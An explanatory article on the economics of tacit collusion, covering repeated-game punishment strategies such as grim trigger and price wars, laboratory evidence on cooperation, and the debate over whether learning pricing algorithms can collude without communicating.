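# Tacit collusion by reward and punishment, and why studies of pricing algorithms look for it

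## What is tacit collusion?

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Economists expect it mainly in markets with a few sellers who can watch each other's prices. Customers in these markets may pay close to what a cartel would charge, even though an investigator would find no agreement between the sellers. Economists have studied the theory since the 1960s, mostly with human managers in mind. Interest has revived because many firms now leave pricing to software, some of which learns by trial and error which prices earn the most.

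Economists use the term "tacit collusion" without implying a conspiracy. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain that the term refers to the outcome, in which prices may look like those of a cartel even if the firms never communicated. They think "tacit coordination" might suit lawyers better. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), a dispute between two cigarette makers, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful".

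### A single round of pricing

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes a market with two firms, I and II. Each can charge a low or high price, and its profit depends on both firms' prices.

| | Firm II prices low | Firm II prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I prices low** | I earns 2, II earns 2 | I earns 6, II earns 1 |
| **Firm I prices high** | I earns 1, II earns 6 | I earns 4, II earns 4 |

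Suppose the firms choose once, neither knowing what the other will do. If firm II prices low, firm I earns 2 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. If firm II prices high, firm I earns 6 by pricing low and 4 by pricing high. Firm I does better with the low price in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, so does firm II. So both price low and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had priced high. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

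Talking alone would not solve the firms' problem. If they promised each other to price high and then played a single round, each would still earn 4 by keeping its promise and 6 by breaking it.

A firm's *best response* is the strategy that earns it the most, given its rivals' strategies. In a single round of the game in the table, the low price is the best response to either choice by the rival. The *competitive price*, which economists also call the static Nash price, is the price at which each firm maximises its one-period profit given its rivals' prices. In the table this is the low price, because when both firms charge it, neither can gain by raising its price alone. A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause. The *monopoly price* is the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. Joint profit in the table is 4 when both price low, 7 when one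 undercuts the other and 8 when both price high, so the high price is both supracompetitive and the monopoly price. Real sellers can choose from a range of prices, and many supracompetitive prices are below the monopoly price.

The competitive price can be higher than cost. The two are equal in the textbook case that Ivaldi and colleagues use, in which two firms sell the same good and have the same unit cost. Suppose a book costs each of two shops $10 and both charge $12. Either shop could charge $11.99 and win all the customers. Each has the same incentive to undercut at any price above $10, so competition drives the price down to cost. But if the products differ, or one shop is closer to some of the customers, a small price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers, and the shop earns less on every sale it would have made anyway. Price cuts then stop being worthwhile somewhere above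 $10, so a shop that charges $11 may already be competing as hard as is profitable for it.

### What repetition changes

Most firms set prices repeatedly, and many can see what their rivals charged last time. Firm I's choice could not affect firm II's in the single round, but over many rounds it can, because firm II may look at firm I's last price before setting its own next price.

Suppose both firms have been pricing high and earning 4 each per period. If firm I cuts its price, its profit rises from 4 to 6 today. But if firm II will respond by pricing low, firm I can expect to earn at most 2 in the next period instead of another 4. If firm II will keep pricing high whatever happens, the cut doesn't reduce firm I's later profit, and firm I should undercut in every period. Whether the high price can last therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do after a cut. Economists call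 the cut a *deviation*, meaning a departure from the price that a strategy prescribes. A *reward-punishment strategy* is a pricing rule under which high prices bring continued high prices, and a deviation brings a spell of lower profit for the deviator.

A *strategy* is a rule that gives a price for every situation the firm might face, whereas the *outcome* is the series of prices that the firms charge. In Harrington's example, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are four such pairs, and a rule must assign either the low or the high price to each, so there are sixteen possible rules. One is to always charge the high price. Another, known as tit-for-tat, is to copy the rival's last price.

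Different strategies can produce the same outcome. Two firms that always price high will keep prices high, and so will two firms that start high and then copy each other's last price. An observer with only the price records could not tell the pairs apart until a firm cut its price. A firm that undercut an always-high rival would earn 6 in every period it kept its price low, while a firm that undercut a copier would earn 6 once and then face a low-priced rival in the next period.

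The gain from a cut comes at once and any loss comes later, so the firm also needs a way to compare profits at different dates. Economists use the *discount factor*, written δ (delta), which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 4 next period counts as 3.6 today, and a profit of 4 the period after counts as 3.24, because the weight on profit *T* periods ahead is δ to the power *T*. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate of *R* per period has δ = 1/(1 + *R*), so a rate of 5% gives a discount factor of about 0.95. A firm with a low discount factor cares mostly about the 6 it can have now.

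Repetition makes lasting high prices possible but not inevitable. If firm II prices low in every period regardless of what firm I does, firm I can do no better than to price low too, and the competitive outcome repeats. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which industries will collude.

### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and innocent high prices

*Explicit collusion* is what most people picture when they think of a cartel. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) defines it as an agreement among competitors that relies on communication or payments between them to suppress rivalry. It cites petrol retailers in Canada, where the competition authority found evidence that sellers had phoned one another to agree on pump prices and when to raise them. *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy* (Harrington, 2021) recounts a failed attempt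 from February 1982, when Robert Crandall, the chief executive of American Airlines, phoned Howard Putnam, his counterpart at Braniff Airlines. Crandall proposed that Braniff raise its fares by 20% and said that American would follow the next morning. Putnam replied that they could not talk about pricing.

The standard illustration of tacit collusion is two petrol stations that can read each other's signs and change their own prices instantly. Neither gains much by cutting its price, since the other will see the cut and respond before many drivers have changed their habits. Both might therefore hold the monopoly price without communicating. Green and colleagues accept the logic but regard such cases as rare. Usually several different sets of high prices would leave all the sellers better off than competition would, and sellers who don't talk may have trouble settling on one. Even the Canadian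 retailers, who also sold petrol, apparently needed to talk by phone.

The boundary between explicit and tacit collusion is less clear than the two definitions suggest. Green and colleagues write that if firms meet once to set up a scheme and afterwards only watch each other's prices, economists would normally call it explicit collusion, while lawyers would probably call it a "tacit agreement". Harrington's lectures use "tacit" more broadly, for any collusion without an express agreement, including cases in which firms signal to each other indirectly. One example is a German auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum, in which every new bid had to exceed the standing bid by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 20 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 18.18 million on blocks 6 to 10, which made the minimum next bid on blocks 6 to 10 about 20 million. T-Mobile bid 20 million on those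 blocks in the next round, and the bidding stopped with each firm holding five blocks.

General Electric and Westinghouse did something similar with price lists. After the makers of turbine generators were convicted of explicit collusion in 1960, a price war halved their prices. In 1963 General Electric published a book of prices, announced the multiplier it would apply to them and ruled out discounts. Westinghouse copied all of this. For the next twelve years the two companies bid with identical book prices and multipliers, and neither cut its prices. It is doubtful that this counts as tacit collusion under the stricter definition, in which the firms do not communicate at all, because a published price list may be a message to a rival. That definition is more relevant to software that sees only market data such as past prices and sales.

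High prices also have causes that involve neither kind of collusion. Where products differ, as with the two bookshops, the competitive price is above cost. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that in a concentrated market, a few large firms may each have some power over price and use it independently, without trying to discipline rivals. If a legal price floor ruled out the low price in Harrington's example, both firms would charge the high price and earn 4. That price would be supracompetitive, but neither firm would be charging it for fear of the other's response.

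Prices can also move together without collusion. When crude oil becomes more expensive, petrol stations that buy at the same wholesale price will raise their prices by about the same amount at about the same time. For reasons like these, Harrington defines collusion by the strategies firms use and treats high prices as a result of them.

### Pricing algorithms

A pricing algorithm is a computer procedure that uses data, such as sales, stock levels or rivals' prices, to set a price or recommend one to a person. The Canadian Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) reports that more than 60 companies sell algorithmic pricing services in Canada, and divides the algorithms into two broad types.

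In the simpler type, a person writes the rule. The Bureau's example is a seller of music memorabilia who programs the price to rise whenever the number of buyers passes a certain level. The program collects data and applies the rule, but it does not learn from the results, so the rule changes only when someone rewrites it.

The other type learns by trying out prices, recording how the market responds and revising its own rule in pursuit of a goal that a person has chosen, normally profit. Harrington divides such a system into a pricing rule, which assigns a price to each situation just as the simpler program's does, and a learning algorithm, which changes that rule according to how well it performs. In the two-price market, a learner might try the low price after a period in which both firms priced high, record the profit that follows, and become more or less likely to do it again. The manager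 who installed it picks the goal and the kind of software, but cannot control, and often cannot understand, which of the sixteen rules it settles on.

It is hard to say how common either type is. *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brings together surveys from 2015 to 2021, mainly of firms with an online presence. A substantial minority used software to monitor competitors' prices. Most of those firms adjusted their own prices by hand or treated the software's figure as a recommendation, and only a small proportion let it change prices automatically. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that pricing algorithms have since become markedly more common and more sophisticated, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have given businesses cheap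 access to tools that can set prices.

Who writes the pricing rule matters a good deal for collusion. The CMA describes a 2016 case of explicit collusion, in which two online sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Harrington imagines a different case, in which two competing booksellers each install a learning algorithm and neither manager knows that the other has done so. Profits dip at first while the programs experiment. Then prices climb and settle above the old competitive level. Both managers are pleased and keep the software, though nobody at either firm proposed, agreed to or foresaw the higher prices.

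Simulations have produced a result similar to the one in the hypothetical bookseller example. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs that learn by trial and error compete in a standard model of a market with few sellers. The programs consistently came to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. Economists still disagree about what such results mean and how far they apply to real markets. Open questions include whether learning algorithms keep prices high because each has learned a strategy that makes price cuts unprofitable for its rivals or for some other reason, and what a competition authority could do in either case.

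## How can the threat of punishment keep prices high?

Whether the threat of retaliation deters a firm from undercutting its rival depends on how much profit the firm would lose and for how long, how much it values future profit relative to current profit, and whether it believes the rival would retaliate.

### Permanent reversion to competition

In the simplest punishment strategy, both firms charge the high price until either deviates, and then both charge the competitive price forever. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. Its use in pricing theory goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), where "supergame" is an older word for a repeated game.

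Suppose firm II uses grim trigger in the two-price market. If firm I never deviates, it earns 4 in every period, which is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ) today. If firm I undercuts, it earns 6 now, and both firms price low from the next period on. Earning 2 per period from then on is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Firm I therefore does at least as well by keeping its price high if

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

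Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 6 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm's total discounted profit is 40 if it keeps its price and 24 if it undercuts, so it keeps its price. With a discount factor of 0.4, the totals are about 6.7 and 7.3, so it undercuts.

The same steps work for any market in which these three profits are known:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

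Economists call the right-hand side the *critical discount factor*. It rises with the profit from undercutting and falls when firms would compete more fiercely without collusion. For example, if two firms pricing low earned nothing in the table, the critical discount factor would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Firms that compete hard when collusion fails have more to lose from its failure, so the high price is easier to sustain.

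The calculation assumes that the firms do not know which period will be their last. If both knew that the market would close after period 100, both would price low in period 100, because neither could be punished afterwards. Since they would price low in period 100 whatever had happened before, neither could use that period to punish a price cut in period 99, so both would price low in period 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. An uncertain end does not cause this problem. If the market has a 5% chance of disappearing after each period, a firm multiplies its discount factor by 0.95.

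Prices can stay high even when firms know when the game will end. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) consider players who think there is a small chance that the other is "crazy" and will follow grim trigger whether or not it pays. If the game is long enough, this doubt can sustain cooperation until near the end.

### Credible threats

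Harrington compares collusion to a contract that no court will enforce. The firms have to impose the penalty for breaking it themselves, so a firm will expect punishment only if punishing it would be in its rivals' own interest when the time came.

A threat that works never has to be used, so it is easy to overlook whether anyone would carry it out. Game theorists call situations *on path* if they arise when everyone follows their strategies, and *off path* if they arise only after a deviation. Suppose one of the two bookshops, which pay $10 per book, threatens to sell at $1 forever if the other undercuts it. If the other shop believes this, it will not undercut, and both shops are playing best responses on path. But if the other shop did undercut, carrying out the threat would lose the first shop $9 on every book it sold, so it would do better not to. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes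 such threats because it requires each firm's strategy to be a best response to the others' in every situation, both on and off path.

Grim trigger passes this test. After a deviation, each firm expects the other to price low whatever happens, so its best response is to price low too. A firm therefore loses no profit by carrying out the punishment, given what it expects of its rival. Fudenberg and Maskin note that such strategies meet this stricter standard, although Friedman explicitly claimed only that they are best responses to each other at the outset.

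Tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the rival's last price, isn't a credible threat in this table, although it looks milder. Suppose both firms use it and firm I undercuts once. In the next period firm II copies the low price, while firm I copies firm II's earlier high price. They then swap prices every period, taking turns to undercut each other. Firm I earns 6, 1, 6, 1 and so on, instead of 4 every period. The cut doesn't pay if 4 + 4δ ≥ 6 + δ, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

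If firm II retaliates after the cut, it will earn 6, 1, 6, 1 and so on. If it overlooks the cut and prices high, both firms go back to earning 4. Firm I faced the same comparison, and a firm with a discount factor above 2/3 prefers the steady 4. So a firm patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would rather overlook a cut than punish it. At exactly 2/3, firm II is indifferent, but the firms still wouldn't always follow the rule, because after a period in which both priced low, either would gain by raising its price.

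### Shorter punishments

Grim trigger is a credible threat, but den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion* that a single low price ends the high prices forever, even if it came from a program that was only experimenting. Firms that sometimes make mistakes would do better with a punishment that ends.

Suppose after a deviation both firms price low for *T* periods and then return to the high price. The deviator gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next *T* periods, so the punishment deters deviation if δ + δ² + … + δ^*T* ≥ 1.

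| Length of the punishment | Lowest discount factor at which it deters |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 1 |
| 2 periods | 0.618 |
| 3 periods | 0.544 |
| 5 periods | 0.509 |
| Forever | 0.5 |

When the discount factor is near 1/2, most of a punishment's deterrent effect comes from its first few periods, because later losses carry little weight. A five-period punishment therefore deters cheating nearly as well as a permanent one.

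But with the payoffs in this table, one period of punishment is not enough to deter undercutting. Harrington uses the table to illustrate a rule under which each firm prices high if the two firms' last prices matched and low if they differed. He writes that following this rule is a firm's best response to a rival that follows it, if the firm gives enough weight to future profits. Under his payoffs, however, a firm that undercuts earns 6 and then 2, while a firm that complies earns 4 and then 4. Both total 8, so a firm that discounts the future at all will prefer to undercut.

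The rule fails in Harrington's table because of the payoffs chosen there. Den Boer and colleagues, who call the same rule "win-stay-lose-shift", show that when neither firm experiments, the discount factor δ must exceed the gain from undercutting divided by the loss from one period of competition. In Harrington's table that ratio is 2/2 = 1, and δ is always below 1. In the two-price market that den Boer and colleagues study, the gain is 0.030 and the loss is 0.115, so the rule works for any discount factor above about 0.27.

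### A price war followed by high prices

No punishment in Harrington's table can be more severe than grim trigger, because a firm can always guarantee itself at least 2 per period by pricing low, and grim trigger already holds it to 2. A harsher punishment would require a price lower than any in the table. Harrington mentions a short spell of very low prices, perhaps below cost, followed by a return to collusive prices.

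Dilip Abreu worked out the theory of such punishments in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986). He looked for the most collusion that firms could sustain at any given discount factor, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what very patient firms could sustain. In passages reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), he argues that the answer depends on how severe a punishment the firms can credibly threaten. The most severe punishment that treats all firms alike has two phases. The firms compete very aggressively for one period (the "stick"), then return to the most collusive outcome that the punishment can sustain (the "carrot").

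Adding a third price to the two-price table shows how this works. This price-war price is far below the low one, and both firms lose 1 if both charge it. If only one firm charges it, the other does best by charging something else and earns 1. Both firms follow the same rule. Each charges the high price until one deviates. After any deviation, both charge the price-war price for one period and then return to the high price. If either firm fails to take part in the price war, they repeat it in the next period.

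| | Profit this period | Next period | Each period after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| **While prices are high:** keep the high price | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undercut, then take part in the price war | 6 | −1 | 4 |
| **When a price war is due:** take part | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Escape it, then take part in the repeat | 1 | −1 | 4 |

While prices are high, a firm that undercuts gains 2 now and loses 5 in the next period, so it keeps its price high if 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4. When a price war is due, a firm that stays out of it also gains 2 now and loses 5 in the next period, so it takes part if δ ≥ 0.4. The two conditions are the same here because of the numbers in this example, but in general a firm has to check both.

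Grim trigger, the threat of permanent competition, sustains the high price only if the discount factor is at least 0.5, but the threat of a one-period price war also works for discount factors between 0.4 and 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.4, a firm facing the price war and the recovery after it can expect profits worth 1.67 today, compared with 3.33 if competition lasted forever. Above 0.6, permanent competition would hurt the firm more, but either threat is enough to sustain the high price.

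The threat of a price war is credible because high prices return only after both firms have taken part in it. A firm would earn 2 more on the day by staying out, so without the return to high prices, neither would take part.

This also solves a problem that had complicated the theory. A firm that is supposed to punish a rival must be deterred from skipping the punishment, the rival must then be deterred from letting that pass, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin describe earlier strategies for players who do not discount future payoffs, in which each level of punishment lasts long enough to enforce the one before. With discounting, these strategies can fail. In one of their examples, the punisher loses 2 per period while the victim is held to 0. Each further level of punishment would have to hurt more than the last, but lengthening a punishment adds little once the extra periods are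 far in the future.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that any series of prices that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce can also come from a simple strategy with one punishment for each firm. That punishment follows any deviation by the firm, large or small. If the firm deviates from its own punishment, the punishment starts again. A plan for two firms therefore consists of three paths: the prices they intend to charge, the punishment for firm I and the punishment for firm II.

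Punishments that treat the firms differently can sometimes be harsher than the stick and carrot, but Abreu found that their structure is much more complicated and could not describe them as fully.

### The market used in studies of algorithms

The two-price table makes the arithmetic easy, but it leaves firms no choice about how far to undercut. Calvano and colleagues had their algorithms compete in a market with differentiated products and a range of prices, and den Boer and colleagues use the same one. Each customer buys from one of two firms or from neither. If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the firm's share of all potential customers is

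e^(4(2 − *p*)) / [e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *r*)) + 1].

Economists call this a *logit* demand function. The 2 stands for each product's quality, the 4 for how readily customers switch when prices differ, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the firm's profit per potential customer is (*p* − 1) times its share.

| | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit |
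|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |
| The firm undercuts as profitably as it can | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 |
| The rival does so | 1.925 | 1.66 | 0.201 |

Because the products differ, the firm's most profitable price cut is large, from 1.925 to about 1.66. This lowers its margin on each sale from 0.925 to 0.66 but raises its share of customers from 36% to 62%. Cutting all the way to the competitive price would earn the firm less, only 0.368.

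With these profits, grim trigger sustains the monopoly price if δ is at least (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40%. Their baseline discount factor is 0.95, so their simulated firms are easily patient enough for the threat to work. Even one period of competitive prices would deter a cut for any discount factor above about 0.65.

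A firm with a lower discount factor may still be able to sustain a smaller price increase. If both firms charge 1.60, each earns about 0.2725, and the best undercut, to about 1.53, earns 0.2777. The critical discount factor for this price is only about 0.1. Near the competitive price, a firm gains very little by undercutting because its price is already close to its best response. The loss from a return to competition is large by comparison. In a market like this, impatience mainly limits how far prices can rise above the competitive level. The two-price table doesn't show this because it has only one high price.

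### The folk theorem

The theory explains how firms can sustain high prices, but it also explains too many other outcomes. Sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Game theorists call this result the *folk theorem* because it circulated among them before anyone published it.

Rivals can push a firm's profit down only so far if the firm responds as well as it can. In Harrington's table this minimum is 2, because a firm that prices low earns at least that much whatever its rival does. According to the folk theorem, if firms are patient enough, any combination of average profits that the market can generate can arise in equilibrium, provided every firm gets more than its minimum. Friedman had covered the combinations that are better for every firm than competition. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to profits below the competitive level, which matters in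 markets where a rival can push a firm lower than competition would, as in the price-war example. They proved this for any two-player game while still requiring threats to be credible.

With three or more players, they also had to assume, roughly, that the players' profits can vary separately. Players who carry out a punishment may need a reward for it later, which is impossible if the others always receive the same as they do.

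In the two-price market, the firms could charge the high price in every period and earn 4 each. They could alternate between high and low prices and average about 3 each. They could also both charge the high price in odd periods and let firm I undercut firm II in even periods. Firm I would then average about 5 and firm II about 2.5, which is better for firm II than competition. Finally, they could charge the low price in every period, which is an equilibrium at any discount factor.

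The folk theorem allows for many equilibria but, as the textbook chapter *Supergames* puts it, "provides no guidance on which ones will be played". This seriously limits its use for predicting prices and is also a practical problem for the firms. Harrington stresses that a reward-punishment strategy is worth adopting only if a firm believes that its rivals have adopted one too. Suppose both firms are pricing low and firm I would like to move to the high price. If it raises its price alone, its profit falls from 2 to 1 until firm II follows, and firm II may not understand the increase as an invitation. *Supergames* adds that the standard analysis assumes each player knows the others' available strategies and what they would earn from them, which is seldom quite true in a real market.

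The theory of punishment does not explain how sellers who don't talk could come to expect the same strategy from each other. For the same reason, Harrington separates whether pricing algorithms can collude from whether they can learn to. They plainly can collude, because a programmer could write a reward-punishment strategy into the software. Finding out whether they can learn to collude requires evidence about how learning algorithms behave.

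### Would the firms call off the punishment?

Subgame perfection ensures that no firm wants to abandon a punishment on its own, but Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that the firms may want to abandon it together. Under grim trigger, once one firm undercuts, both earn 2 forever when they could be earning 4. The firm that kept its price high might well propose returning to high prices, and the firm that cut its price would agree. If both firms expect this in advance, a price cut brings no lasting loss of profit, so the threat doesn't deter it. The same objection applies to Abreu's price war, in which both firms lose 1 and would rather go straight to the high prices.

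Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the firms never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of the same plan. Permanent competition after a deviation fails this requirement, but they show that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets it if the punishment benefits the victim of the deviation.

In Harrington's table, this would mean that a firm that undercuts its rival must then price high for one period while the rival prices low. The deviator earns 1 and the victim earns 6, and then both return to the high price. If the deviator prices low during its punishment, the punishment starts again. The victim has no wish to renegotiate, because it would earn only 4 by forgiving. Undercutting earns the deviator 2 more now and 3 less in the next period, so the punishment deters it if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Accepting the punishment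 is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3. If the punishment lasts two periods, the δ needed to meet both conditions falls to about 0.58, not far above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs.

The first step resembles tit-for-tat, because the victim undercuts the firm that undercut it. But under tit-for-tat, the firm that cut its price first then retaliates as if the punishment were a new offence, and the two take turns undercutting each other forever. Here, both firms recognise the victim's low price as a punishment, and they return to high prices when it is over.

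In other markets the prospect of renegotiation restricts collusion more. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that sell an identical product to customers who always choose the cheaper one. One firm can't easily profit while punishing the other, because the punished firm can charge slightly less and take the customers. If the punisher uses a predictable price, the firms can't sustain any collusion. If it randomises its price, very patient firms can share the full monopoly profit, but only if each receives at least about 32% of it. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, a share of just over one ninth is enough. Both conditions allow an even split, so in these examples renegotiation mostly rules out very unequal arrangements.

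The objection also has less force when the firms cannot talk. Farrell and Maskin describe players who communicate after a deviation, which fits a cartel better than two sellers who only watch each other's prices. If sellers who don't communicate had difficulty settling on the high price, they may have just as much difficulty agreeing to forgive a cut. This reply is not conclusive, because two firms that once reached high prices without communicating might do so again, and each may expect the other to try.

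## When does the threat work, and do human sellers use it?

In the two-price market, grim trigger deters price cuts if the firms' discount factor is at least 1/2. Many markets have more than two sellers, secret discounts, fluctuating demand or firms with unequal costs, and any of these can make a cut harder to deter. The calculation also assumes that the sellers are already charging the high price, which they would have to reach without talking to each other.

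### The number of sellers

Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same unit cost, and earn a joint profit of *M* per period when they all charge the monopoly price. Each earns *M*/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less wins every customer and earns almost *M* for one period. Under grim trigger the price then falls to cost, and no firm earns anything from then on. Each firm therefore keeps its price high if

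*M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The critical discount factor is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each additional firm leaves the others with a smaller share of the profit to lose and more of their rivals' sales to gain. *M* cancels out, so the condition is the same for any price between cost and the monopoly price. Firms too impatient to sustain the monopoly price therefore can't sustain a smaller increase either, although firms with differentiated products can.

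The condition is easy to meet. At an interest rate of 5% a year, as many as 21 firms are patient enough to collude if they set prices once a year, and over 7,000 are if they set prices daily. Nobody expects thousands of sellers to collude tacitly, so something other than impatience must usually prevent tacit collusion.

In laboratory markets, where people act as sellers and earn money according to their profits, collusion becomes difficult with far fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises an experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) in which markets with two sellers were more collusive than markets with four. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people. Collusion declined from two sellers to three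 and again from three to four, whether sellers chose prices or quantities.

More practice seems to help two sellers collude, but not four. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Those with two sellers gradually became more collusive, but none with four became permanently collusive. Average output with four sellers stayed above the competitive level, so prices were below the competitive price.

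Extra sellers may hinder collusion by changing how much each can gain from cheating. When *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude* held the incentive to collude constant, the number of firms had no direct effect. But sellers also have trouble coordinating. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that letting firms communicate raised profits for any number of firms. If incentives alone had been enough to sustain collusion, communication should have made little difference.

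### Patience and doubts about the rival

Researchers have studied patience mostly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating corresponds to pricing high and defecting to pricing low. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which served as the discount factor.

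When no punishment could sustain cooperation, 34% of people cooperated in the first round of their first game, but only 14% did in the first round of their seventh. When punishment could sustain it, the figures were 51% and 49%. People learned to defect when the theory rules out cooperation, but about half also defected when the theory allows it.

Patience had only a small effect on cooperation until people had some practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 points in the fifteenth.

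One reason why people defect even when cooperation could last is that they don't know what the other player will do. Suppose firm I in Harrington's table thinks that firm II will either use grim trigger or always price low. If firm I tries the high price and firm II prices low, firm I earns 1 instead of 2 in the first period. The critical discount factor ignores this loss because it assumes that the rival will cooperate. Allowing for the loss, firm I should try the high price only if it is confident enough that firm II uses grim trigger:

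| Discount factor | Confidence that firm I needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where players needed little confidence in each other for cooperation to be worthwhile. By the fifteenth game, 63% of people cooperated in treatments where 50% confidence was enough, compared with 20% in the others. A firm can therefore be patient enough to collude and still have good reason to price low.

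Most people who cooperated were also prepared to punish. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most play in 15 of 17 treatments, and unconditional cooperation was rare in nearly all of them. Researchers inferred these strategies from players' choices or asked players to state their plans in advance. Tit-for-tat was popular even though its threat is often not credible, so players evidently used punishments without making sure that each would be worth carrying out.

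Players seem to have cooperated mainly for future profit. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, players could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last, and they cooperated less if it was. Generosity towards strangers in a separate game did not predict cooperation where punishment could sustain it.

Another experiment in their survey tested whether players would call off a punishment that hurt them both. Players could exchange non-binding proposals about how much effort to put into a joint project. The researchers added a medium level of effort, which in theory was the most that players could sustain if they were free to renegotiate. Few chose it, so the prospect of renegotiation did not limit cooperation in the way the theory predicted. It may still have influenced punishments, because cooperative players were more forgiving in the version where the theory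 called for short punishments.

### Price cuts that rivals cannot see

Firms that sell to other businesses often negotiate prices in private, so a firm that loses sales may not know whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. George Stigler raised this problem in 1964, according to *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007). Edward Green and Robert Porter later analysed a market in which firms see the market price but not each other's output. In such a market, a low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or only that demand is weak.

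The two-price market can illustrate their argument. Suppose demand is weak in one period out of ten, at random, and each firm earns 1 in weak periods whatever the prices. A firm that priced high and earned 1 cannot tell whether demand was weak or its rival undercut it. If the firms ignore such periods, nothing deters a secret price cut. So after any such period, both firms price low for two periods and then return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.9, this two-period price war deters undercutting, but a one-period price war would not.

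Since undercutting isn't profitable, each firm can work out that weak demand must have caused the bad period. They start the price war anyway, because a firm that expected its rival to excuse bad periods would undercut. Although neither firm ever undercuts, they fight a two-period price war after every ten periods of high prices, on average.

Severe punishments reduce firms' profits in such a market. With two-period price wars, each firm's total discounted profit is about 34.4, compared with 37 if the firms could see each other's prices. Under grim trigger it would be 28.5, because the first weak period would end the high prices forever. When prices are visible, a severe threat costs the firms nothing as long as it deters price cuts.

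Porter's 1983 study of an American railway cartel in the 1880s is the classic application of the theory. The cartel's freight rates alternated between cooperative periods and price wars, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory, but real price cuts could still have started some of the wars.

People in laboratory experiments also adapt their punishments to uncertainty. In one that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, each player's choice had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite. Strategies that tolerated a few bad results, or returned to cooperation after punishing, accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% without such errors.

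The threat of a price war doesn't always deter secret price cuts. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider firms that can see each other's sales but not prices, in a market where total demand is fixed. Suppose two firms start a price war whenever either has more than 70% of sales. When both charge the same price, each might have a 10% chance of exceeding that share by luck. If one firm cuts its price slightly, its own chance might rise to 11%, while its rival's falls to 9%. A price war is no more likely than before, so the threat doesn't deter the cut. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that in a broad class of such markets, no punishment that treats the firms alike can sustain any collusion.

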